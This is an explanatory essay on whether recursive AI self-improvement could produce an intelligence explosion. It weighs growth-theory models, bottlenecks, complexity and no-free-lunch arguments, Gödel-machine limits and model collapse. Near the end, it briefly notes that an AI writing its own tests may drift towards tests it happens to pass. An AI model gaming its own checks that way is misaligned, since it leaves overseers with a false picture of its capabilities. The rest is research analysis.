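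Under Jones's equation, exponential growth in technology requires exponential growth in research effort. In the long run this requires more people, so the growth rate depends on population growth. With a fixed research workforce and any positive β, percentage growth keeps falling instead of sustaining its own acceleration. Jones designed the equation to remove an implausible prediction of faster growth, so it is a demanding test of Good's argument.

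### When AI does the research

Suppose now that AI can do all the research and that *A* is the efficiency of its algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort then rises one for one with *A*, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Replacing *R* with *A* in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

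growth of A = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The growth rate therefore rises as technology improves if λ is larger than β (*r* above 1), stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller than β (*r* below 1).

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.812), or about 5.3, times the length of the first. With β at 1, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling takes one year in every case.

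| β (with λ = 0.8) | r | Ten doublings if research effort rises with A | Ten doublings if research effort is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 years | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10 years | 344 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 years | 1,023 years |

Self-improvement fades in the bottom row, but automation still cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from 1,000 years to 20. The equation sets no upper limit on the gains.

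The one-for-one assumption requires that gains in training efficiency carry over to running the model, and that a larger AI workforce does not run short of computing power for its experiments. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases research effort by only *s* percent, the condition becomes *r* × *s* > 1. With *s* at 0.5, *r* would have to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition of this form, but split *s* into the effect of efficiency on AI capability and the effect of capability on research effort.

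The model also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous, not more intelligent. Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it therefore describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. It is a lower bound only if the assumptions about labour are right. Ord writes *r* for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, so the value in the table's top row would be 1.3 in his notation, but the threshold is still 1.

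### Tasks that resist automation

Full automation is a strong assumption. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens when automation is only partial. They drew on William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever is hard to make more productive. Farming became so efficient that it now makes up a small part of a rich economy, while services that are harder to improve make up more. Similarly, if research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, its speed comes to depend on the tasks that machines do badly.

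How much this matters depends on how well one task can substitute for another. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where tasks substitute fairly easily, *s* is the share of research that AI performs. With *r* at 1.6, growth speeds up once AI performs more than 62.5% of the research, since 1.6 × 0.625 = 1. Growth would still accelerate even if people kept doing the rest indefinitely.

The result is very different if every task is essential. Suppose nine tenths of research time goes on tasks that AI speeds up in proportion to *A*, and one tenth on tasks that only people can do, at a fixed speed. Research effort can then never exceed ten times its starting level. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, growth first speeds up, peaking at about 24% above its initial rate when *A* has risen a little over fivefold. It returns to its initial rate when *A* has risen about 24-fold, and then keeps falling. Someone who measured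 growth early would find real acceleration and could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

But people may keep automating the remaining tasks. In one version of their model, Aghion, Jones and Jones suppose that people automate a constant fraction of them each year. The economy then settles into steady growth, with automation taking the place of population growth. Faster automation can make growth explosive. Benjamin Jones (2025) later identified three factors that determine how much AI speeds up a field of research: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A high score on one task is weak evidence of AI's productivity across the tasks it performs, and no evidence of its share of tasks or the strength of the bottlenecks.

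### Several loops at once

Better AI software can help design chips, better chips can run more automated software researchers, and both can raise the income that pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend Jones's theory to a network of technologies and combine these feedback loops into one condition for explosive growth.

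The idea is to make a square table with a row and a column for each technology or stock of equipment. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% rise in one of them speeds up additions to itself or another. Growth becomes explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself, exceeds 1. For example, suppose a 1% rise in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% rise in chip quality speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Growth in either technology alone would fade, because 0.6 is below 1. Together they have a dominant eigenvalue of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so growth in both accelerates.

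Even if every field has diminishing returns, returns overall may not diminish. This corrects arguments that consider each technology separately, including Thorstad's, which takes Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance one at a time.

The economists' condition for explosive growth, summarised in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, depends on labour's current share of income, the degree of diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. Using published estimates of returns, they find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. In a separate simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. These figures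 depend on the estimated returns as well as on the theory.

Revenue and investment form a slower loop. A more capable model brings in more money, and the company spends some of it on chips and data that help produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening at individual AI companies, even if AI has had little effect on the wider economy. Their condition for self-improvement to speed up adds the strength of the economic loops to that of the research loop. In the fading case above, where *r* is 0.8, economic loops with a combined strength above 0.2 would bring the total above 1.

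That sum assumes, among other things, that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't unless manufacturers expand, which takes longer than changing software. Acceleration through this loop could therefore be self-sustaining and still take many years. Trammell and Korinek (2025), reviewing the economics of advanced AI, conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research.

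Economic history offers a precedent for a loop like this. Ord cites a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. The population figures for most of this period are rough estimates, and the loop depended on births rather than software. Still, his result suggests that a feedback loop through ideas can keep growth accelerating for a very long time.

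The loop weakened when richer societies stopped having more children as their incomes rose. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why in general terms. Growth can go to infinity when the inputs an economy can accumulate have increasing returns, meaning that doubling all of them more than doubles output. If one input, such as labor, stops accumulating, the rest may no longer have increasing returns. AI workers could make labor accumulate again, because a richer economy can build more of them. A shortage of chips, energy or some essential human skill could again stop an input from accumulating.

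### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. A single number for AI capability combines the two. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so a company's models could get better and better at speeding up training code while improving much more slowly at, say, managing a building project. This distinction puts Salvaggio's objection about the "self" into a form that researchers could test.

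Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep raising them at a sufficient rate. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency makes efficiency grow 0.3% faster. If each 1% rise also reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capability by 0.4%, growth in broad capability slows by about 0.1%. AI research would then accelerate while the abilities that matter to most people improved more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think a lack of suitable data could cause this. They also expect some gains in algorithm research to carry over to coding and much of mathematics, because answers in those fields are also easy to check.

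AI research has similar divisions. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any compute, the total only halves. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the easily improved parts run out. An AI company could go through several spurts, each in a different part of the research process.

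### The time needed for each round

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to train a model, test it and put it to work before that model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether capability can reach infinity in a finite time.

He argues that if every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total at the end of the year is finite. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, as in the earlier example of rounds that halve in length, and their gains add up without limit.

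Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², capability *A* starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five rounds.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the earlier case, where *r* is 1.6 and the first doubling takes one year, the thirteenth doubling would take about a month and the thirtieth less than a day. Retraining a large model might become impossible at that pace, though some changes, such as adjusting the software around a model, have much shorter cycles. Ord concludes that a process of this kind will by default grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in finite time.

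A minimum generation time therefore rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. It restrains growth in Good's looser sense only if the gain from each round is also limited. For example, if each round takes at least a month and at most doubles capability, capability can rise at most 4,096-fold in a year.

### Research that cannot run in parallel

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that Jones's equation predicts implausibly fast progress when the number of AI researchers becomes very large. With λ at 0.8, the equation implies that a billion times as much research effort makes progress about 16 million times as fast. Nobody has observed anything like this. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity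 in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others.

The same is true of AI research. More chips can run more experiments side by side, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one. Researchers also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort can be used at once with the available tools. Simulators that allow parallel testing and software that coordinates teams of AI agents can raise that limit, but people or AI systems have to develop those tools too.

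Trammell distinguishes three outcomes, depending on how fast the limit rises. If it rises as quickly as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still fast enough, an explosion occurs later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the notation above, the limit restricts *s*. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, suppose usable effort rises by 0.8% for each 1% rise in *A*. All the doublings combined then take about 10.8 times as long as the first, compared with 5.3 times without the limit. If usable effort rises by only 0.625%, growth no longer accelerates.

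Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and some of his points support that view. New AI researchers can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Copies of one current model tend to share biases, as the reader of Kirk-Giannini's draft objected, but developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. These advantages could bring a large one-time gain, but nobody knows whether the limit would keep rising after that. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents stop helping.

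Even if past data show that *r* has been above 1, his model leaves open whether self-improvement on fixed inputs will explode, because human research has probably never grown quickly enough to reveal the limit. If *r* has been below 1, it will not explode in either his model or the standard one.

### What the theory leaves to measurement

Romer and Jones wanted to explain economic growth, and neither paper depends on any view about AI risk. Some people who now apply their work to AI, including Davidson and Ord, do have such views. In the theory, self-improvement accelerates only while the feedback outweighs diminishing returns, so Good's "unquestionably" becomes conditional.

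The theory does not supply values for the exponents, which may not stay constant. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists who worked on the Cunningham team's paper, say the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

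Romer set β to 0 because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, but he wrote that whether they are running out is "an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve". Five years later, Jones concluded that Romer's equation did not fit the record of industrialised economies.

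## Complexity theory, no-free-lunch theorems and other arguments that it cannot happen

Growth theory doesn't settle whether self-improvement speeds up, because the answer depends on exponents that have to be measured. Some critics think mathematics makes the measurement unnecessary. They argue that certain problems are too hard for any machine, however intelligent, or that no learning method can be good at everything.

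### How costs grow with the size of a problem

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps a computer needs to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. For a delivery driver planning a route, *n* could be the number of cities to visit. With some methods the number of steps grows as n³, so doubling *n* multiplies it by eight. Trying every setting of *n* on-off switches takes 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the number of steps.

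Suppose the largest problem that anyone can now solve has size 50 in both cases. The table shows what more computing power would buy.

| Computing power | Largest size if cost grows as n³ | Largest size if cost grows as 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50 | 50 |
| A thousand times as much | 500 | 60 |
| A million times as much | 5,000 | 70 |
| A billion times as much | 50,000 | 80 |

If solving a problem of size n takes n³ steps, a million times the computing power multiplies the size that can be solved in a given time by 100, since 100³ is a million. If it takes 2^n steps, the same increase adds only about 20 to the size, since 2^20 is about a million.

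Theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method. The class NP contains those where a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables makes a logical formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2^n of them. SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Problems at least as hard as every problem in NP are called NP-hard. Most theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

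### The argument applied to AI design

The writer Ramez Naam used computational complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion in two blog posts, which the independent essayist Gwern Branwen quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still struggle to simulate molecules, because the computation required rises steeply with the size of the molecule. He thought designing minds was probably similar. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence of level *N* grows as N², he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

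The 70% comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70% of 2. But this assumes that a level-1 team can design only a level-1 machine, when Naam has just supposed that the team built a level-2 machine. If one unit of effort is enough for level 2, then two units are enough for level 2.83, so the successor is 41% more intelligent than its designer. Naam's second post uses this more sensible starting point. A reader's spreadsheet then showed the gains shrinking towards a ceiling, which for N² is level 4.

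The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every AI designs its successor from scratch in a fixed time. Engineers usually start from the existing design. If each AI has to do only the design work for the difference between its own level and the next, the levels run 2, 3.46, 5.09, 6.80 and so on, with no ceiling and gains that approach 2 per round. In the terms of growth theory, *r* is 0.5, so percentage growth fades.

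Naam also assumes that an AI's research output rises in proportion to its intelligence. If the research needed to reach level *N* grows as N^k and the AI's research output grows as N^m, progress accelerates when *m* is larger than *k*. With *k* at 2, an AI twice as intelligent as another would have to do more than four times as much research. Even if the research needed grew exponentially, doubling with each extra point of intelligence, AI could keep gaining points at a constant rate if each point also doubled its research output. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with the same structure, in which the rising difficulty of research competes with the boost that better AI gives to later research and with the delay before that boost arrives.

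### Gwern's replies and protein folding

Gwern reconstructs the general argument and disputes nearly every step. The argument is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others, which would bring only slightly larger rewards and have little effect in the long run.

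Protein folding, which Naam gave as an example of an exponentially hard problem, is a good test of the argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Theorists proved in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models. A chain of 100 amino acids with three possible positions each has about 5 × 10^47 shapes, too many for any computer to try. Yet in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do.

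Part of the explanation is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Some protein chains are hard to fold, but these may be chains that no organism makes. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, often within seconds. Gwern gives similar examples from other problems, such as an exact solution of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip) for 85,900 cities. AI developers likewise do not have to find the best design for every specification. But neither this argument nor NP-hardness shows whether the next improvement in AI is an easy case.

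AlphaFold also gives approximate answers. Its typical error in the 2020 test was about the width of an atom, which is good enough for many purposes. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers had by 2007 found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard, even for very small networks, so the developers of every current language model have settled for good weights instead.

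But approximation does not always help. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that, for many optimisation problems, the proof implies it is NP-hard to get an approximation even slightly better than a standard method provides. One example is Max Cut, which involves dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the best result, and improving on that guarantee is as hard as SAT. This again applies to the worst case, and a program may do much better on the networks people care about.

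Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two machines whose running time grows as n³ can differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better chips or more efficient code. Gwern concludes that one agent could handle problems several times larger than another. That is right for n³, but a speedup helps much less with 2^n, as the table shows. A millionfold speedup triples the solvable size if the starting size is 10, but adds only 2% if it is 1,000. For the same reason, faster chips alone would never have solved protein folding by trying every shape.

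Changing the problem mattered more. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without searching for the one with the lowest energy. It uses patterns in well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and comparisons between related proteins in different species. Gwern gives more mundane examples, such as warehouse operators who put barcodes on the floor because robots navigate badly without them. An AI developer can similarly try another kind of improvement if one takes too many resources. But AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory work that no program could have skipped, so the example also shows why progress may be slow.

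Gwern's last major reply is that small advantages can bring large rewards. By the standard rating formula, the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good answer to somebody who thinks AI will have little effect on the world, but it is less relevant to recursive self-improvement. A slightly better researcher does not necessarily produce a much better successor, even though a slightly better player takes most of the prizes in a contest.

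Gwern also allows that a complexity result might rest on a conjecture that turns out to be false, but ranks this as the least important way around hardness. For example, many theorists had assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve SAT grows as 2 to the power of some constant times the number of variables, *n*, even when each clause has only three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, because an algorithm exists whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler refutation, which came within a month.

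OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is no different from trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. A theorem about how the computation required grows as problems become arbitrarily large can be correct and still have no bearing on any problem that fits in a computer. This applies to proofs that a problem is hard as well as to proofs that it is easy.

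### Adams on hardness

Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research laboratory, defends the hardness view in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He objects that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness has a technical definition that applies to every possible method, including methods that only a superintelligence could think of. He argues that any AI faces hard problems just as people do, and that people could deliberately build barriers out of them, as cryptographers do. His argument is aimed at AI risk in general rather than recursive self-improvement.

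Adams is right that the definition of hardness doesn't depend on who is solving the problem, but that means hardness applies to people as much as to a superintelligence. Aaronson makes this point in a passage that Gwern quotes, saying that P ≠ NP would limit both brains and computers, and that machines could surpass people just by having better rules of thumb.

The comparison with cryptography is weaker than Adams suggests. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case and then choose sizes that make them harder, whereas nobody chose the problem of improving AI for its difficulty. Cryptography is also less secure than he implies when he writes that serious people are mostly not worried about AI breaking it. Seven months later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed.

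### What VP ≠ VNP implies

In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about arithmetic that resembles P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of turning an *n* × *n* table of numbers into a single number. For a 2 × 2 table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with minus signs on half the products in the determinant and none in the permanent.

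The determinant can be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no such method exists for the permanent. For an *n*-by-*n* matrix, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

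This is a real example of what Adams has in mind, because no AI will ever find an efficient recipe of that kind. But the result is limited. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would exceed n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. The bound applies to exact answers, and for tables without negative numbers, theorists have known since 2001 how to approximate the permanent efficiently. Fortnow adds that the result does not settle P versus NP, since ordinary programs may be much more powerful than additions and multiplications alone. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%. It had been 97% before the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

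How the proofs were found is more relevant to AI than what they prove. In the argument that Gwern reconstructs, theorem proving is one of the tasks that are too hard for any agent to do much better than another. General theorem proving is harder than SAT, and no program can do it in every case. Yet AI systems settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1970s. This again shows that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to what AI can achieve, though it is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

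### The no-free-lunch theorems

Another argument is that no intelligence can be generally better than another. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well on unseen examples when averaged over every possible task. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search. Any two methods that never evaluate the same point twice have identical results when averaged over every possible function from a finite set of points to a finite set of values.

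A small case shows why. Suppose three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, each have a hidden value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. The aim is to find a 1. One method checks the points from left to right, and the other from right to left.

| Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Value at *c* | Looks needed from the left | Looks needed from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never finds it | never finds it |
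| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method succeeds on the first look for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and fails for one. A rule that chose its second point after seeing the first value would get the same totals.

The theorem assumes that all eight functions are equally likely. This is the same as setting each value by a fair coin toss, so the values already seen don't help predict the rest. Even a slight regularity can make one method better. Suppose the values never fall from left to right, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. If the function contains a 1, a search from the right finds one at the first look, while a search from the left takes two looks on average.

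With 100 points there are 2^100 functions, and fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description shorter than 90 bits. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise. Real problems have structure, since science would be impossible if they didn't. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly replies to people who use the theorem against general AI that it holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the more interesting possibility that a stronger theorem might hold for realistic environments, but only as a question.

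### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural network library, inferred from the no-free-lunch theorem that intelligence exists only in relation to specific problems. He argued that a human brain is specialised in being human and might not survive long in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied to the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

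Yudkowsky replies with Laplace's 18th-century rule for predicting a possibly biased coin, which puts the chance of another head after *M* heads and *N* tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. The rule works well for a coin with any bias and does little worse than guessing for a fair one. It is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads, and a person who can also spot repeating patterns is more general still. One method can be more general than another in any world that has patterns, even though none is best in every possible world. Aaronson more bluntly called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign", though he also found some valuable critiques in the essay (Aaronson).

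Chollet's argument about the environment does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. He held that intelligence develops through a body, a culture and a set of tools, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself increase a factory's output. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional power over the world. In his view, civilisation as a whole designs AI, and no single machine could do so.

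Yudkowsky answers that people's brains differ very little in size and speed, so the achievements of the cleverest people set no limit on what a much larger or faster mind could do. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. The example refutes the general claim that one machine cannot overtake a civilisation's knowledge. But Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate games with very little computation, while AI researchers have to run expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works.

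Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could not do new physics or biology experiments, progress might be only 50 times as fast. He has no data behind the figure, but he and Chollet disagree largely about how big it should be. The environmental limit Chollet describes is then like a bottleneck in growth theory, which can slow self-improvement a great deal without preventing it.

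Chollet also observed that science and the economy already improve themselves, and that science still advances linearly while consuming more and more effort. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially. But GDP and scientific discoveries are different measures, and we can't work out the returns to research from either one without also measuring the inputs.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

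In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its measure of success. Part of the program searches for proofs. The program can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now is better than continuing to search with the current code.

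The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, had shown that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine would therefore miss some real improvements. It would also have trouble verifying its successors. Axioms of this kind cannot be used to prove their own consistency, so the machine cannot prove that a successor using the same axioms will prove only true things. It could prove this of a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

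*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general intelligence. Under its definitions, no agent with limited resources can itself establish that it, or a modified successor, will perform well across tasks it has not seen. The paper accepts that an agent can still improve its measured performance on tasks it has seen.

These limits apply to certainty, which engineers rarely have. A company tests a new chip without proving that it is better in all circumstances. Suppose an AI makes 100 changes to itself that its tests approved, of which 60 raise its performance by 1% and 40 lower it by 1%. It ends up about 22% better, even though its tests were wrong about 40 of the changes. The lack of a guarantee matters more when one bad change could do irreversible damage, but that makes self-improvement dangerous rather than impossible. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent program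 inspired by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, tests its changes on coding benchmarks and does not try to prove that they help.

Another limit comes from the theory of what computers can calculate at all. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a proof that a system cannot leave its class of computable problems by modifying itself a finite number of times. This limit leaves room for substantial improvement. Given enough memory and time, a computer from 1970 could calculate anything that a modern one can, even though computers have improved since then.

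### Loops with no outside signal

A language model can write text for training its successor, which can then do the same. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why this alone does not lead to improvement. If the successor is trained only to reproduce the original's probabilities, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Training on more of the original's text brings the successor closer to the original but does not reward it for being better.

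With a finite amount of text, the copy gets worse. A similar loss occurs if somebody draws 100 marbles at random from a bag of mixed colours, putting each one back before drawing the next, then fills a new bag in the proportions drawn and repeats the process with that bag. Rare colours sometimes fail to appear, and once lost they never return. If diversity is the chance that two random draws differ in colour, each round reduces it by 1% on average, so about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds. With 1,000 marbles per round, about 90% would remain, but diversity would still keep falling.

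An outside signal can prevent this, and it doesn't have to stay large. In another of the paper's calculations, each new model mixes what it learns from the previous one with some real-world data. If the real share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the original error disappears even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error remains forever, because the error disappears only when the shares add up without limit. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result of Zenil's as requiring an outside signal that never fades, but the 2026 paper withdraws that condition as too strong and describes its thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

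The signal can also come from sources other than human writing. A chess program that plays itself generates all its own games, but the rules decide who wins. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and timing rewritten code shows whether it runs faster. Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as outside correction. Many experiments in AI research also provide it, because a developer can train a small model with a new method and measure the result. Neither their argument nor Salvaggio's microphone comparison applies to a laboratory that tests its ideas, though every test uses some of the laboratory's experimental compute.

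The evidence from practice fits this account. Chen and colleagues rank the signals used in self-improvement by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and find that demonstrated improvements follow the same order. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which language models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse. Both works survey or discuss other people's experiments on particular models, so they do not establish how future systems will behave.

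The tests may also have to improve, which is a harder problem. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, and a fixed benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. If the AI also writes the new tests, it may drift towards tests that it happens to pass. Growth theory includes this possible outcome, in which narrow capabilities accelerate but broad ones do not.

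### What an impossibility proof would need

Only two of these arguments rule anything out outright. A model that only imitates its predecessor will not improve, and a machine that accepts only changes it can prove are good will have to reject some good ones. Companies don't develop AI in either of these ways. Chollet's point about the environment and the need for outside tests both limit self-improvement, because experiments take time and some abilities are hard to test. Computational hardness could also limit it severely, if the work needed to improve AI grows much faster than the amount of research that better AI can do.

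To prove from computational hardness that recursive self-improvement cannot happen, someone would have to define the problem of improving AI precisely and show that it is hard in the cases developers face, at sizes that matter, even for approximate solutions. They would also have to show that the work needed for further improvements grows faster than the research effort each improvement adds. Complexity theorists have not proved this, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not help because they assume a world without patterns. Self-improvement could still require too many resources to sustain itself, but that depends on the returns to research, which economists have tried to measure in other technologies.

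## Measured returns to research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how much harder research gets as a technology advances. It tests an assumption behind many growth models, including Romer's, that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. Both versions conclude that this assumption fails almost everywhere. The Alfred Sloan Foundation and the European Research Council funded the work, which had nothing to do with AI risk, although Thorstad and others have since used it in that debate.

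### Chips, crops and medicine

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the average income of men with a university degree. If that average is $50,000, a company that spends $100 million has 2,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money went on equipment. The paper counts ideas as percentage improvements, and acknowledges that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

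"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort in semiconductors using the combined research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. Since the growth rate hardly changed, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

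American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seed rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and sixfold for wheat. Research productivity for corn fell by a factor of 52, because yield growth slowed while effort rose. The declines are smaller when research on herbicides and pesticides is included, and the productivity of cotton research then rises by 1.3% a year, the only increase in the paper's summary of results.

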